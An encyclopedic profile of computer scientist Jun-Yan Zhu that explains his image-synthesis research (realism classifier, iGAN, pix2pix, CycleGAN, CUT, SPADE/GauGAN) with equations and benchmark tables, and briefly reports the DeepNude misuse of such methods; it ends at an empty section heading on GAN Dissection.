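# Jun-Yan Zhu: from image synthesis at Berkeley to generative models at Carnegie Mellon

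## Career, honours and the problem of making images look real

Jun-Yan Zhu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who works on generative models of images, which are trained on examples such as photographs and produce new ones resembling them. Zhu co-developed iGAN, pix2pix, CycleGAN and SPADE, methods from 2016 to 2019 that edit photographs or turn one kind of picture into another. CycleGAN is the best known. Zhu also leads Carnegie Mellon's Generative Intelligence Lab, where students and researchers study how artists and other creators can use such models without losing control of their own work.

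### Posts and collaborators

Zhu graduated in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012. His homepage lists two papers from that year at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, including one on classifying cancer in microscope images of tissue. He started a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked under Alexei Efros.

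At that stage he worked mostly with existing pictures. His stated aim in Facebook Research's *Jun-Yan Zhu*, a profile that came with a fellowship in 2015, was to help people see what is in the huge mass of photographs online, much of which nobody may ever look at. One project, AverageExplorer, let users explore a photo collection through average images, each a blend of many photographs.

He finished the Ph.D. in 2017 and went to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) as a postdoctoral researcher with William Freeman, Josh Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba. He then became a research scientist at Adobe Research, part of the company that makes Photoshop. The exact date he joined Adobe is unclear, but it was between 2018, when he won a dissertation award while still at MIT, and early 2020. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (Tewari, Fried and colleagues, 2020),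 a survey he co-wrote, appeared in April 2020, and its library record lists his affiliation as Adobe Research next to a Carnegie Mellon email address. He arrived at Carnegie Mellon in 2020, according to the university's *Zhu Named 2023 Packard Fellow for Work with Generative AI*.

Zhu appears to have been promoted from assistant to associate professor in mid-2026, though Carnegie Mellon seems not to have announced it. In February 2026 the university called him the Michael B. Donohue Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Robotics, and the Robotics Institute's staff list, *All RI People*, still gave that title in May. By July his own page on the institute's website listed him as associate professor, above a biography with the old title.

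Zhu has worked with several of the same co-authors throughout his career. Efros co-wrote most of the Berkeley papers and was still working with Zhu in 2024, on tracing generated images back to the model's training images. Eli Shechtman of Adobe Research has been a co-author since a 2014 paper on taking better portraits. Richard Zhang, also at Adobe, completed a Berkeley doctorate under Efros in 2018 and shared first authorship with Zhu on a 2017 method for colouring photographs. Two of the four methods that established Zhu's reputation had someone else as first author, Phillip Isola for pix2pix and Taesung Park for SPADE. Isola also co-wrote CycleGAN, on which Park and Zhu shared first authorship.

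### Honours

The 2015 Facebook Fellowship supported Zhu's doctoral research. In 2018 the dissertation, *Learning to Synthesize and Manipulate Natural Images*, won the David J. Sakrison Memorial Prize, which Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences gives for outstanding doctoral research. It also won the Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award of ACM SIGGRAPH, a professional association for computer graphics. In its citation (ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives, *SIGGRAPH 2018 Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award*), SIGGRAPH called the dissertation arguably the first systematic attempt to synthesise natural images with deep neural networks. SIGGRAPH also praised Zhu for releasing code that both researchers and visual artists were using and that had received more than 22,000 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub.

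In 2023 Zhu received the US National Science Foundation's CAREER award, which goes to early-career faculty who lead advances in their field and serve as role models in research and education. He also received a Packard Fellowship, which gave him and 19 other scientists and engineers $875,000 each over five years, with a good deal of freedom in how to spend it. In CMU Graphics' *Jun-Yan Zhu named 2023 Packard Fellow* (2023), Zhu's colleagues link the fellowship to his work on letting creators keep control and receive payment, including methods for removing copyrighted material from existing models.

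Samsung named Zhu an AI Researcher of the Year in 2024, an award that goes to five researchers under 35 and comes with $30,000 (Lindahl, 2024). In 2026 he became one of 126 Sloan Research Fellows, early-career scholars in the United States and Canada. Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* describes his research on giving creators control over what a model produces and fair credit to the people whose work trains it. SIGGRAPH had honoured Zhu for getting computers to make convincing pictures, but descriptions of his work from 2023 onwards focus on obligations to artists.

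### A classifier for realism

The early technical problem was how a program could tell whether a picture looks real. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and almost every possible grid looks like static. Researchers call the small region of grids that look like photographs the manifold of natural images, and a program that makes or edits pictures has to produce grids within that region. Nobody knows how to write rules for this, and learning them from human ratings is impractical because a picture can look wrong in far more ways than any feasible set of ratings could cover.

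In *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to distinguish ordinary photographs from composites that a program had pasted together. This substitute task let them train the network without anyone rating the training images for realism.

The composites came from LabelMe, a public collection of photographs in which people had already traced the outlines of objects. For an object in one photograph, say a building, the program looked for another building elsewhere in the collection with nearly the same outline. It scaled and moved the new building to cover the old one, softened the edge, and combined the two pictures pixel by pixel:

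I = αF + (1 − α)B

Here F is the new object, B is the background photograph and I is the composite. The mask α is 1 inside the object, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the softened edge. Because the new object has the same category and roughly the same shape as the old one, the scene usually still makes sense, and the flaws are mainly in colour, lighting and texture. When the team pasted objects at random instead of matching them, the network mostly picked up the sharp edges around the pasted piece and did significantly worse.

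The main training set had about 11,000 photographs containing about 25,000 objects. The team took VGG, a 16-layer network that already recognised objects in photographs, and fine-tuned it to separate photographs from composites. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a small amount of data or for a narrow purpose. The final layer learned at ten times the rate of the layers below it, which already picked out useful visual features.

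The paper acknowledges a weakness in the substitute task, which treats composites as fake even when they look perfectly real. A network might also succeed by detecting traces of pasting that no person would notice, and then its score would have little to do with realism.

For the test, Zhu and colleagues used 719 pictures that Jean-François Lalonde and Efros had assembled for an earlier study: 180 photographs, 180 composites that looked realistic to human observers and 359 that did not. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen realistic picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unrealistic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

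| Method | Trained on human realism labels? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lalonde and Efros, colour comparison without the object's outline | No | 0.61 |
| Lalonde and Efros, with the outline | No | 0.81 |
| Original VGG network plus a simple classifier | Yes | 0.76 |
| Network trained on composites | No | 0.84 |
| Network trained on composites plus a simple classifier | Yes | 0.88 |
| People | – | 0.91 |

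For the human figure, the team had about 13 online workers rate each picture and compared their average ratings with the original observers' labels. The figure roughly measures how well people agree with each other, so 0.84 without any realism labels is close to the ceiling. The comparison between 0.76 and 0.88 is more informative because the two systems share a network design and the same human labels, and differ only in whether the network had trained on composites first. That training evidently gave the network information about realism that training on object recognition had not.

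Half of the "realistic" pictures in the test were plain photographs, and the network had been trained to tell photographs from composites. Some of its 0.84 score may therefore come from that skill rather than from ranking composites the way people do.

Hand-traced outlines helped but were not essential. The score fell to 0.78 with composites cut out fully automatically, or to 0.84 with human labels added. On a separate set of 720 indoor pictures, a version trained on broader data reached 0.83.

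### Using the score to repair a picture

A score of this kind can also guide an edit, because it is possible to calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Zhu and colleagues let a program adjust the brightness and contrast of the pasted object in each of the three colour channels, six numbers in all, and search for the setting that minimised

E = −f(I) + w · E_reg

where f(I) is the network's realism score for the composite. E_reg is a penalty for moving far from the object's original colours or changing its hue, so that a white horse does not end up yellow. The weight w, which the team set to 50, balances the two. The network itself stays fixed during the search.

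Online workers then compared pairs of results from four methods, and the team converted their 43,140 comparisons into ratings that averaged about zero. For unrealistic composites, recolouring raised the rating from −0.024 for plain cut-and-paste to 0.311, while two older colour-matching methods scored 0.123 and −0.410. Recolouring made almost no difference to composites that already looked realistic (from 0.263 to 0.279) and slightly lowered the rating of untouched photographs (from 0.287 to 0.196). The older methods did much worse in both cases because they match the object's colours to the background whether or not the colours need correcting.

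The same score could help choose which object to paste into a scene. When the network picked from 25 candidates, its choices averaged 0.285 in human ratings, compared with −0.033 for the object with the closest shape and −0.252 for a random pick.

Without the colour penalty, the search sometimes produced extreme colours. According to the team, neither the photographs nor the composites in the training data contained such colours, so the network had no basis for scoring them. They added the recoloured pictures to the training set as fakes, retrained the network and recoloured the objects again. With the penalty back in place, the average human rating rose from −0.162 to 0.117 over three successive networks.

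Retraining could not fix everything, because the composites always swapped an object for a similar one. This gave the network little chance to learn about perspective, layout or which objects belong together, and no good examples of, say, a boat looking odd in a car park.

### From classifier to generator

That cycle of optimising against a classifier, collecting the results as fakes and retraining resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator, much like the realism classifier, is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

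The generator's input is a latent vector, a list of numbers usually drawn at random, and changing the numbers changes the image. The program in the 2015 study tuned six colour settings for one picture at a time. GAN training instead adjusts the generator's weights so that any latent vector should give a convincing image.

In the original version, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from latent vector z. Both networks train on the same quantity:

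V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent vectors

Training the discriminator raises V by moving D towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones, while training the generator lowers V. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can lower V only by making images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. The adversarial loss is the part of the training objective that rewards the generator for this. It is used to adjust the generator much as the realism score was used to adjust the six colour settings. The calculation runs backwards from the discriminator's output to the pixels, then to the weights that produced them.

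The discriminator has to keep training as well. A fixed classifier has blind spots, as the extreme colours showed, and a generator trained against it would learn to exploit them. But two networks that keep adjusting to each other may never stabilise, and Shirvani's survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) lists optimisation and stability among the difficulties of GANs. SIGGRAPH's award citation describes the realism study as an early precursor of conditional GANs, whose generators take a given input, such as a sketch, with or without random numbers.

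Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the main method for image generation, and Shirvani describes them as a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, often guided by a written description.

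## Berkeley: editing and translating images with iGAN, pix2pix and CycleGAN

The 2015 realism classifier could guide the recolouring of a pasted object, but it could not reshape the object or paint a new one. A GAN's generator allows both, because a small change to the latent vector usually gives a slightly different picture of the same kind of thing. At the time, though, GANs mostly generated pictures from random vectors, so users could not control the result.

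### iGAN: editing through the latent vector

In *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, Zhu, Krähenbühl, Shechtman and Efros (2016) gave users that control with a tool called iGAN. They trained a separate GAN on each kind of picture, such as 50,000 shoes from the retailer Zappos or 126,000 outdoor views of churches. Each generator turned a latent vector of 100 numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image.

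The program starts by looking for the latent vector that best reproduces the user's photograph:

z₀ = the z that minimises distance(G(z), photograph)

The distance combines differences in pixels with differences in the features that an object-recognition network extracts from the two images. A search from a random starting point often ended at a poor match, and a stable result took more than 100 starts, which was too slow for a live tool. The team therefore trained another network to predict the vector and used the search only to refine the prediction. On images of shoes, the combination had an average error of 0.140, compared with 0.155 for the search alone and 0.210 for the prediction alone.

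The user then paints a colour, sketches an outline or drags part of the object, and the program moves the vector to minimise

Σ‖f(G(z)) − v‖² + 5‖z − z₀‖²

v is the colour or edge pattern the user wants at a given spot, and f(G(z)) is what the generated image has there. The second term keeps the new vector close to the old one, so the rest of the object does not change too much. Each update takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the picture changes as the user paints.

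The generated shoe is small and lacks detail, so the last step transfers the edit to the original photograph. The program generates eight frames along a straight line from the old vector to the new one. It estimates how each part of the image moves and changes colour between frames, then applies the accumulated changes to the photograph. Adding the pixel differences directly had produced artefacts because the generated shoe and the real one did not line up exactly.

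Edits stay plausible because the program can choose only among images that the generator can make. If a user drags the top of a shoe upwards, the rest of the shoe adjusts. If a stroke doesn't fit any shoe, the program follows it only approximately. The final picture is less certain to be plausible, because the program makes it by warping and recolouring a photograph instead of using the generator's output directly.

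Online workers judged 91.5% of real photographs realistic, 48.7% of photographs with transferred shape edits, 25.9% of those with both shape and colour edits, and 14.3% of raw GAN images. Transferring the edits to the original photograph clearly helped, but workers still judged most of the results unrealistic. The brushes could make only rough changes to shape and colour, and could not edit texture. The GAN worked well on neat product pictures and worse on general scenes. A model trained on one kind of object also did worse on others. The shoe model's reconstruction error rose from 0.140 on shoes to 0.398 on handbags.

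### pix2pix: learning from pairs

With iGAN, the user edits a picture stroke by stroke. Image-to-image translation instead converts a whole picture into another depiction of the same scene, such as a sketch into a photograph or a map into an aerial view. Researchers had usually built a separate method for each such task. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) proposed pix2pix, a single method for all of them. It needs paired data, in which each input comes with its correct output.

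The obvious way to use pairs is to penalise the difference between the generated picture and the correct one. But an input often has several plausible outputs. If a bus in a street plan could be red or blue, the safest guess is a greyish colour in between, and uncertainty about where an edge lies produces blur in the same way. An adversarial loss discourages both, because grey, blurry pictures are easy to recognise as fake. pix2pix combines the two:

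L_cGAN = average of log D(x, y) + average of log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))

Total = L_cGAN + λ · average of |y − G(x, z)|

Here x is the input, y is the correct output and z is random noise. The last average is the L1 distance, the absolute difference between pixel values, and λ is 100. The two networks compete over L_cGAN as in an ordinary GAN, but the discriminator sees the input as well as the output, so it can reject a realistic photograph that doesn't match the input.

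In early experiments the generator learned to ignore the random noise z. The team switched to dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, but the outputs for a given input still varied very little.

The generator is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers to a compact summary and then expands it again. Direct links from each shrinking layer to the matching expanding layer carry across details that stay in place, such as the edges in a photograph being coloured. In a separate set of training runs, removing these links lowered accuracy on the street-scene test below from 0.55 to 0.29.

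The discriminator classifies overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels as real or fake and averages the results. The L1 term already handles the overall layout, so the discriminator only has to check fine detail. Patches of 16 × 16 gave sharp pictures with visible tiling. Classifying the whole image at once lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.42, possibly because the larger discriminator is harder to train.

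For the test, Isola and colleagues used Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes with maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. They generated photographs from the maps and ran a recognition network on them. The network's accuracy shows how much of the intended scene is recognisable.

| Training loss | Per-pixel accuracy | Per-class accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 alone | 0.42 | 0.15 |
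| Adversarial, discriminator does not see the input | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial, discriminator sees the input | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| L1 plus adversarial without the input | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| L1 plus adversarial with the input (pix2pix) | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.26 |

When the discriminator did not receive the input and the loss had no L1 term, the generator produced nearly the same street image every time. Adding L1 mostly fixed this, so giving the discriminator the input made only a small difference in the final method.

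The adversarial loss was less useful when the task had one right answer. For turning photographs into label maps, L1 alone scored 0.86, while L1 combined with the adversarial loss scored 0.83. A specialised colouring method that Zhang had developed with Isola and Efros fooled people on 27.8% of trials, compared with 22.5% for pix2pix.

pix2pix did not need much data. Training on 400 pictures of building facades took under two hours on one graphics card, and a day-to-night model used images from just 91 webcams.

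### CycleGAN: learning without pairs

Many tasks have no paired images. Nobody can photograph the scene Monet painted in 1873, and there is no correct zebra image for a given photo of a horse. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used two separate collections of images with no matches given, such as 939 pictures of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

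CycleGAN trains two generators together. G turns images from collection X into images like those in Y, and F goes the other way. Each has its own discriminator:

L_G = average of log D_Y(y) + average of log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))

L_F = average of log D_X(x) + average of log(1 − D_X(F(y)))

These losses check only that a generated zebra looks like a zebra, and G could meet them while ignoring which horse it started from. The cycle loss therefore penalises G and F when a round trip fails to return the original image:

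L_cyc = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Total = L_G + L_F + λ · L_cyc, with λ = 10

In practice, the team replaced the logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable. Zili Yi and colleagues independently published a similar method, DualGAN, at the same conference.

The cycle loss forces the translation to be reversible but does not select the right match. Suppose there are three horses (1, 2 and 3) and three zebras (A, B and C). G can match them one-to-one in six ways, each of which reproduces the zebra set exactly, so D_Y cannot distinguish the output from real zebras. F also has six options, so 36 combinations of G and F pass both discriminators. The cycle loss is zero only when F undoes G, which leaves six combinations, one for each matching. If G turns 1 into B, 2 into C and 3 into A, and F reverses this, the loss is zero even if horse 1 plainly has the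 same pose as zebra A.

The tendency towards sensible matches must have another source, probably the generator's design. A network of this type can repaint a horse's coat more easily than it can move the horse's legs, so keeping the pose is the easy solution. This would explain why CycleGAN did well on changes of colour and texture but barely changed the picture when the team tried to turn dogs into cats.

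To measure realism, the team showed online workers a real and a generated image side by side and asked which was real. Twenty-five participants judged each algorithm, each doing 10 practice trials and 40 scored ones. Participants who could not tell the images apart would be fooled about 50% of the time. CycleGAN fooled them on 26.8% of trials with aerial photographs made from maps and 23.2% with maps made from aerial photographs, while no competing unpaired method fooled them on more than 2.6%. At a higher resolution, CycleGAN did at least as well as pix2pix (37.5% against 33.9% for aerial photographs, and 16.5% against 8.5% for maps).

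The results on Cityscapes were different. The table below adds a stricter measure, class overlap, which compares the predicted and correct areas for each category. It then averages over categories, so rare objects count as much as roads.

| Training | Labels to photo: accuracy | Overlap | Photo to labels: accuracy | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle loss alone | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
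| Adversarial losses alone | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial plus forward cycle | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial plus backward cycle | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CycleGAN | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, with pairs | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The forward cycle starts from X and the backward cycle from Y. The pix2pix scores are higher than in the previous table, probably because the team retrained pix2pix with CycleGAN's network design.

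Zhu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of loss are critical. Their results support this well for turning photographs into labels, but less well for turning labels into photographs, where the forward cycle alone slightly outperformed the full method. A poor generator can also score fairly well on per-pixel accuracy. With adversarial losses alone, the generator produced the same label map for every photograph and still scored 0.53, presumably because most street scenes have road and buildings in similar places.

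In some cases, it may be impossible to close the gap between CycleGAN and pix2pix. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. This is an instance of the horse-and-zebra problem, since swapped labels are just as reversible as correct ones. It also failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse, because the training pictures of wild horses contained no riders. When translating Monet's paintings, it often turned daytime into sunset, so for that task the team added an identity loss, which penalises a generator for changing an image that already belongs to its target collection.

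### Hidden signals and dropping the cycle

Zhu and colleagues had noticed that translating an image and then translating it back restored the original closely, even when the image in between should hold much less information, as a map does compared with an aerial photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found out how in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, using a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph.

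The generator had encoded the details in the map as variations too faint for people to see. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, and so did JPEG compression. Chu and colleagues could also make the second generator produce nearly any chosen aerial photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map.

This is a serious objection because the cycle loss was supposed to make the translated image keep the content of the original. Many different aerial photographs correspond to one map, so an ordinary map does not contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph perfectly, and training rewarded the generators for hiding the missing details in the map. A low cycle loss is therefore poor evidence that the visible content has survived. CycleGAN's visible results could still be good, as the human study showed.

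Zhu helped develop a replacement. Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, dropped the second generator and the cycle, arguing that strict reversibility is often too restrictive. Their method, CUT, compares patches. A patch from the zebra's forehead should resemble the horse's forehead more than it resembles the horse's legs or the grass. The first half of the generator, plus a small extra network, turns each patch into a vector, and the loss for an output patch v is

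−log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / (exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σ exp(v·v⁻/τ)) ]

Here v⁺ is the input patch at the same position, the v⁻ are other patches from the same input image, and τ is 0.07. The loss is small when v is much closer to v⁺ than to the v⁻. Adding patches from other images to the v⁻ made the results worse.

CUT had an FID of 45.5 on translating horses to zebras, compared with CycleGAN's 77.2. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Per-pixel accuracy on Cityscapes rose from CycleGAN's 55.9% to 68.8%, and training was 40% faster and used 31% less memory. A lighter version, FastCUT, was faster still but did worse than CycleGAN on cats to dogs, with an FID of 94.0 against 85.9. CUT sometimes failed, for example by putting the stripes on the background when a horse was in an unfamiliar pose.

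### What people did with the code

Artists and programmers quickly found uses for the Berkeley team's code that the papers had not covered. Christopher Hesse's edges2cats turned line drawings into cats, Mario Klingemann made portraits from sketches, and Memo Akten built the interactive work *Learning to See: Gloomy Sunday*. Others used pix2pix to remove backgrounds or generate colour palettes. Isola and colleagues included these projects in a later version of their paper as signs that the method was easy to adapt, but noted that the projects were not controlled experiments and might use modified code.

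The same ease also helped people with worse aims. In June 2019, people could use an app called DeepNude to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Jezebel reported that the app's developer, who used the name Alberto, said he had built it with an open-source algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley. That description fits both pix2pix and CycleGAN.

Alberto withdrew the app after an outcry. AFP (2019) reported that critics were concerned copies were still circulating, and quoted the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who objected that abuse was the app's intended use, not a side effect.

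Removing the DeepNude app also left the methods available. In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) warned that anyone could easily recreate it with CycleGAN or pix2pix. They proposed altering photographs in advance so that the translation fails, though this protects only the altered photographs. The approach might work because, in Chu and colleagues' experiments, tiny changes to an input could completely change CycleGAN's output.

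### Diffusion models and the missing pairs

Diffusion models made better pictures than the GANs of 2017, but they were slow because they removed noise over many steps, and adapting them to translation usually required large paired datasets. Parmar, Park and colleagues (2024), with Zhu as senior author, addressed both problems in *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* by returning to CycleGAN's training method. They started with SD-Turbo, a one-step text-to-image model, and fed it the input photograph instead of random noise. A small set of added weights adapts the model to the task, and extra connections carry fine details such as street signs from the input to the output.

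The resulting CycleGAN-Turbo uses one network for both directions, with a caption such as "driving in the day" or "driving in the night" setting the direction. It keeps the adversarial losses and the cycle loss, although Park and Zhu had dropped the cycle loss four years earlier. On night-to-day driving scenes, its FID was 45.2, compared with 92.3 for the original CycleGAN, and people preferred its images in 62.6% of comparisons.

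Most of the improvement seems to come from SD-Turbo's pretraining. On horses to zebras, the FID was 41.0 with the final method and 128.6 when the team trained a similar network from random weights. CycleGAN-Turbo took 0.29 seconds per driving image, compared with about 11 seconds for InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures from written instructions. People preferred InstructPix2Pix for adding fog, because its pictures were more artistic, although it changed the scene more. Training with the cycle loss used a lot of memory, and Parmar and colleagues suggested trying a one-directional method like CUT next.

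The shortage of pairs is worse for models that edit from written instructions. A model that can follow any request would need before-and-after pictures for every kind of edit, and developers often generate these with older models, whose flaws then pass to the new one. Zhu co-wrote *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and replaced the pairs with a vision-language model, a model that answers questions about pictures.

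After each attempted edit, their method, NP-Edit, puts two yes-or-no questions to this model: whether the edit has happened, and whether everything else has stayed the same. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(correct answer)

This loss trains the editing model much as a discriminator's output trains a GAN's generator, except that the vision-language model stays fixed. A second loss keeps the results close to what the original text-to-image model would produce for a caption of the edited scene.

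Without the second loss, the pictures became unrealistic, training broke down, and the overall score on a standard editing test fell from 6.10 to 1.93 out of 10. The fixed judge, like the 2015 realism classifier, missed some flaws. With the second loss but no questions, the score was 4.93, and the model could not reliably remove objects.

NP-Edit has 2 billion parameters and works in four steps. The language model GPT-4o scored its edits and those of Qwen-Image-Edit, which has 20 billion parameters and was trained on pairs. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.36 with its usual 50 steps but 6.06 with four. Even with four, it followed instructions better than NP-Edit (6.82 against 6.16), but NP-Edit made up the difference with more realistic pictures. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that fine details and people's identities can change unintentionally, and that their method inherits the biases of the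 vision-language model.

Another group has since returned to reversibility, this time without an outside judge. In *Bootstrap Your Generator* (2026), a frozen copy of the original text-to-image model guides the edit, and a cycle loss protects the rest of the picture. If an instruction turns a photograph into a cartoon, the reverse instruction should recover the photograph. In a comparison of video edits, people preferred the method's results 75% of the time, according to its ICML 2026 summary, *Unpaired Visual Editing with Self-Consistent Flow Matching*.

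## MIT and Adobe: painting with labels and looking inside image generators

pix2pix could turn a map of labels into a street photograph, but only a small one of up to 256 × 256 pixels, and training became unstable at larger sizes. While still at Berkeley, Zhu worked on this problem with researchers at NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, introduced pix2pixHD, which makes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. They first trained a generator at half that width and height, then attached a second network that added detail at full size. Three discriminators looked at the picture at full, half and quarter size, so that one could check the overall layout while another checked fine texture.

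On Cityscapes, the German street scenes used to test pix2pix, a recognition network labelled 83.8% of pixels correctly in pix2pixHD's images, compared with 78.3% in pix2pix's images and 84.3% in real photographs. People preferred pix2pixHD to pix2pix in 93.8% of comparisons.

### SPADE: keeping the labels

pix2pixHD did much worse on more varied scenes. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, traced part of the problem to normalisation, a routine step in most image generators. Each layer of a network passes on a grid of numbers called activations. Normalisation subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range and makes training easier.

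Suppose a user fills the whole canvas with the label "grass". The map is the same everywhere, so a layer that reads it gives the same activation everywhere, say 3. For a canvas of "sky" it might give 7. Normalisation then subtracts the average:

grass: 3 − 3 = 0

sky: 7 − 7 = 0

Both canvases are now all zeros, so every later layer processes them identically. When the team gave pix2pixHD two maps with a single label each, it produced identical pictures. Real maps usually have several labels, but they consist mostly of large flat regions, so some of their information can be lost in the same way.

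The team's remedy, SPADE, computes a scale and a shift from the label map and applies them after normalisation:

output = γ(m) · (h − μ)/σ + β(m)

Here h is the activation at one position, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that channel, and m is the label map. A small two-layer network computes the scale γ and shift β for each position from the map, which never goes through normalisation. In the example, the first term is still zero (software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero), but the outputs are β(grass) and β(sky), which can differ. The scale has an effect only when activations vary across the picture, as they normally do.

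Because the map enters at every stage, the generator can start from a random vector instead. Different vectors produce images with the same layout but a different appearance. Another network can also compute the vector from a reference photograph, so a user can paint a lake and mountains and then give the scene the lighting of a sunset photograph.

Park and colleagues compared SPADE with pix2pixHD on Cityscapes and two datasets with greater variety, COCO-Stuff (118,000 training images and 182 labels) and ADE20K (about 20,000 images and 150 labels). In each cell of the table below, the pix2pixHD score comes first.

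| Dataset | Class overlap (%) | Pixel accuracy (%) | FID (lower is better) | People preferring SPADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-Stuff | 14.6 → 37.4 | 45.8 → 67.9 | 111.5 → 22.6 | 86.6% |
| ADE20K | 20.3 → 38.5 | 69.2 → 79.9 | 81.8 → 33.9 | 83.7% |
| Cityscapes | 58.3 → 62.3 | 81.4 → 81.9 | 95.0 → 71.8 | 53.6% |

The paper also gives SPADE's class overlap on COCO-Stuff as 35.2% in its text and other tables. Both figures are more than twice pix2pixHD's. On Cityscapes, people were close to evenly split.

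Most of the improvement on the two varied collections came from other changes the team made to the training, not from the new layer. When they applied those changes to pix2pixHD without SPADE, its overlap rose to 32.7% on COCO-Stuff and 38.3% on ADE20K. Adding SPADE raised these only to 34.4% and 39.0%. On Cityscapes, the other changes barely helped (58.8%) and SPADE helped more (62.2%). A better argument for SPADE may be that the team's own generator scored higher than the improved pix2pixHD on all three collections with about half the parameters (96 million compared with 183 million).

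Another group questioned whether SPADE needs to be spatially adaptive. *Rethinking Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) reported that the scale and shift are mostly uniform within a region of one label, because the small network takes in only a limited neighbourhood and many regions are larger than that. On this account, SPADE works mainly because it gives each layer information about which label is present. *Efficient Semantic Image Synthesis via Class-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) reached the same conclusion from the values in the original trained generator. But neighbouring labels seem to help somewhat. When Park and colleagues restricted the small network to one pixel at a time, so that it could use only the label at that spot, overlap fell by about 2.5 points on each collection.

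### GauGAN and NVIDIA Canvas

NVIDIA built a painting demonstration around SPADE, named it GauGAN after the painter Paul Gauguin, and unveiled it at its technology conference on 18 March 2019, as Synced's *GTC 2019* reported. Users paint with labels such as sand, sky, sea and snow. NVIDIA's announcement, Salian's *Stroke of Genius*, described how a newly drawn pond reflects nearby trees and how changing "grass" to "snow" can remove a tree's leaves. The network learned these effects from a million photographs, in which ponds usually have reflections and snow often appears with bare trees.

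At SIGGRAPH's 2019 conference, GauGAN won both Best in Show and the Audience Choice award at Real-Time Live, a competition for graphics that run as the audience watches. ACM SIGGRAPH's *SIGGRAPH 2019 Real-Time Live! Audience Choice Award* credits Park, Liu, Wang and Zhu. According to NVIDIA's *A Pigment of Your Imagination* (2019), Liu developed the network and the app with the other three, and people made more than 500,000 images with the public version in just over a month.

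Park, the first author, was a Berkeley doctoral student and did the work during an internship at NVIDIA. Liu and Ting-Chun Wang were NVIDIA researchers, and the paper lists Zhu under both NVIDIA and MIT. It does not list the four's individual contributions. NVIDIA also supplied the computers and the engineers who helped build the demonstration. Two of those engineers, Chris Hebert and Gavriil Klimov, presented it at SIGGRAPH with Liu and Park.

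At first NVIDIA did not plan to turn GauGAN into a product, according to Electronic Design's *With GauGAN, AI Painting Will Never Be the Same*. But concept artists and art directors from film and game studios took an interest, and in June 2021 the company released NVIDIA Canvas, a free desktop app for owners of its RTX graphics cards. Tack's launch announcement, *As Fast as One Can Gogh*, listed 15 materials to paint with, nine styles and a training set of more than five million images. Users can save the result as a Photoshop file. NVIDIA's *Decoding How the Generative AI Revolution BeGAN* documents the connection with Zhu's research, stating that GauGAN "directly led to" Canvas. In January 2022 a newer model, GauGAN2, gave Canvas four times the resolution, and in August 2026 NVIDIA was still offering the app as a beta.

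### GAN Dissection: finding the tree units

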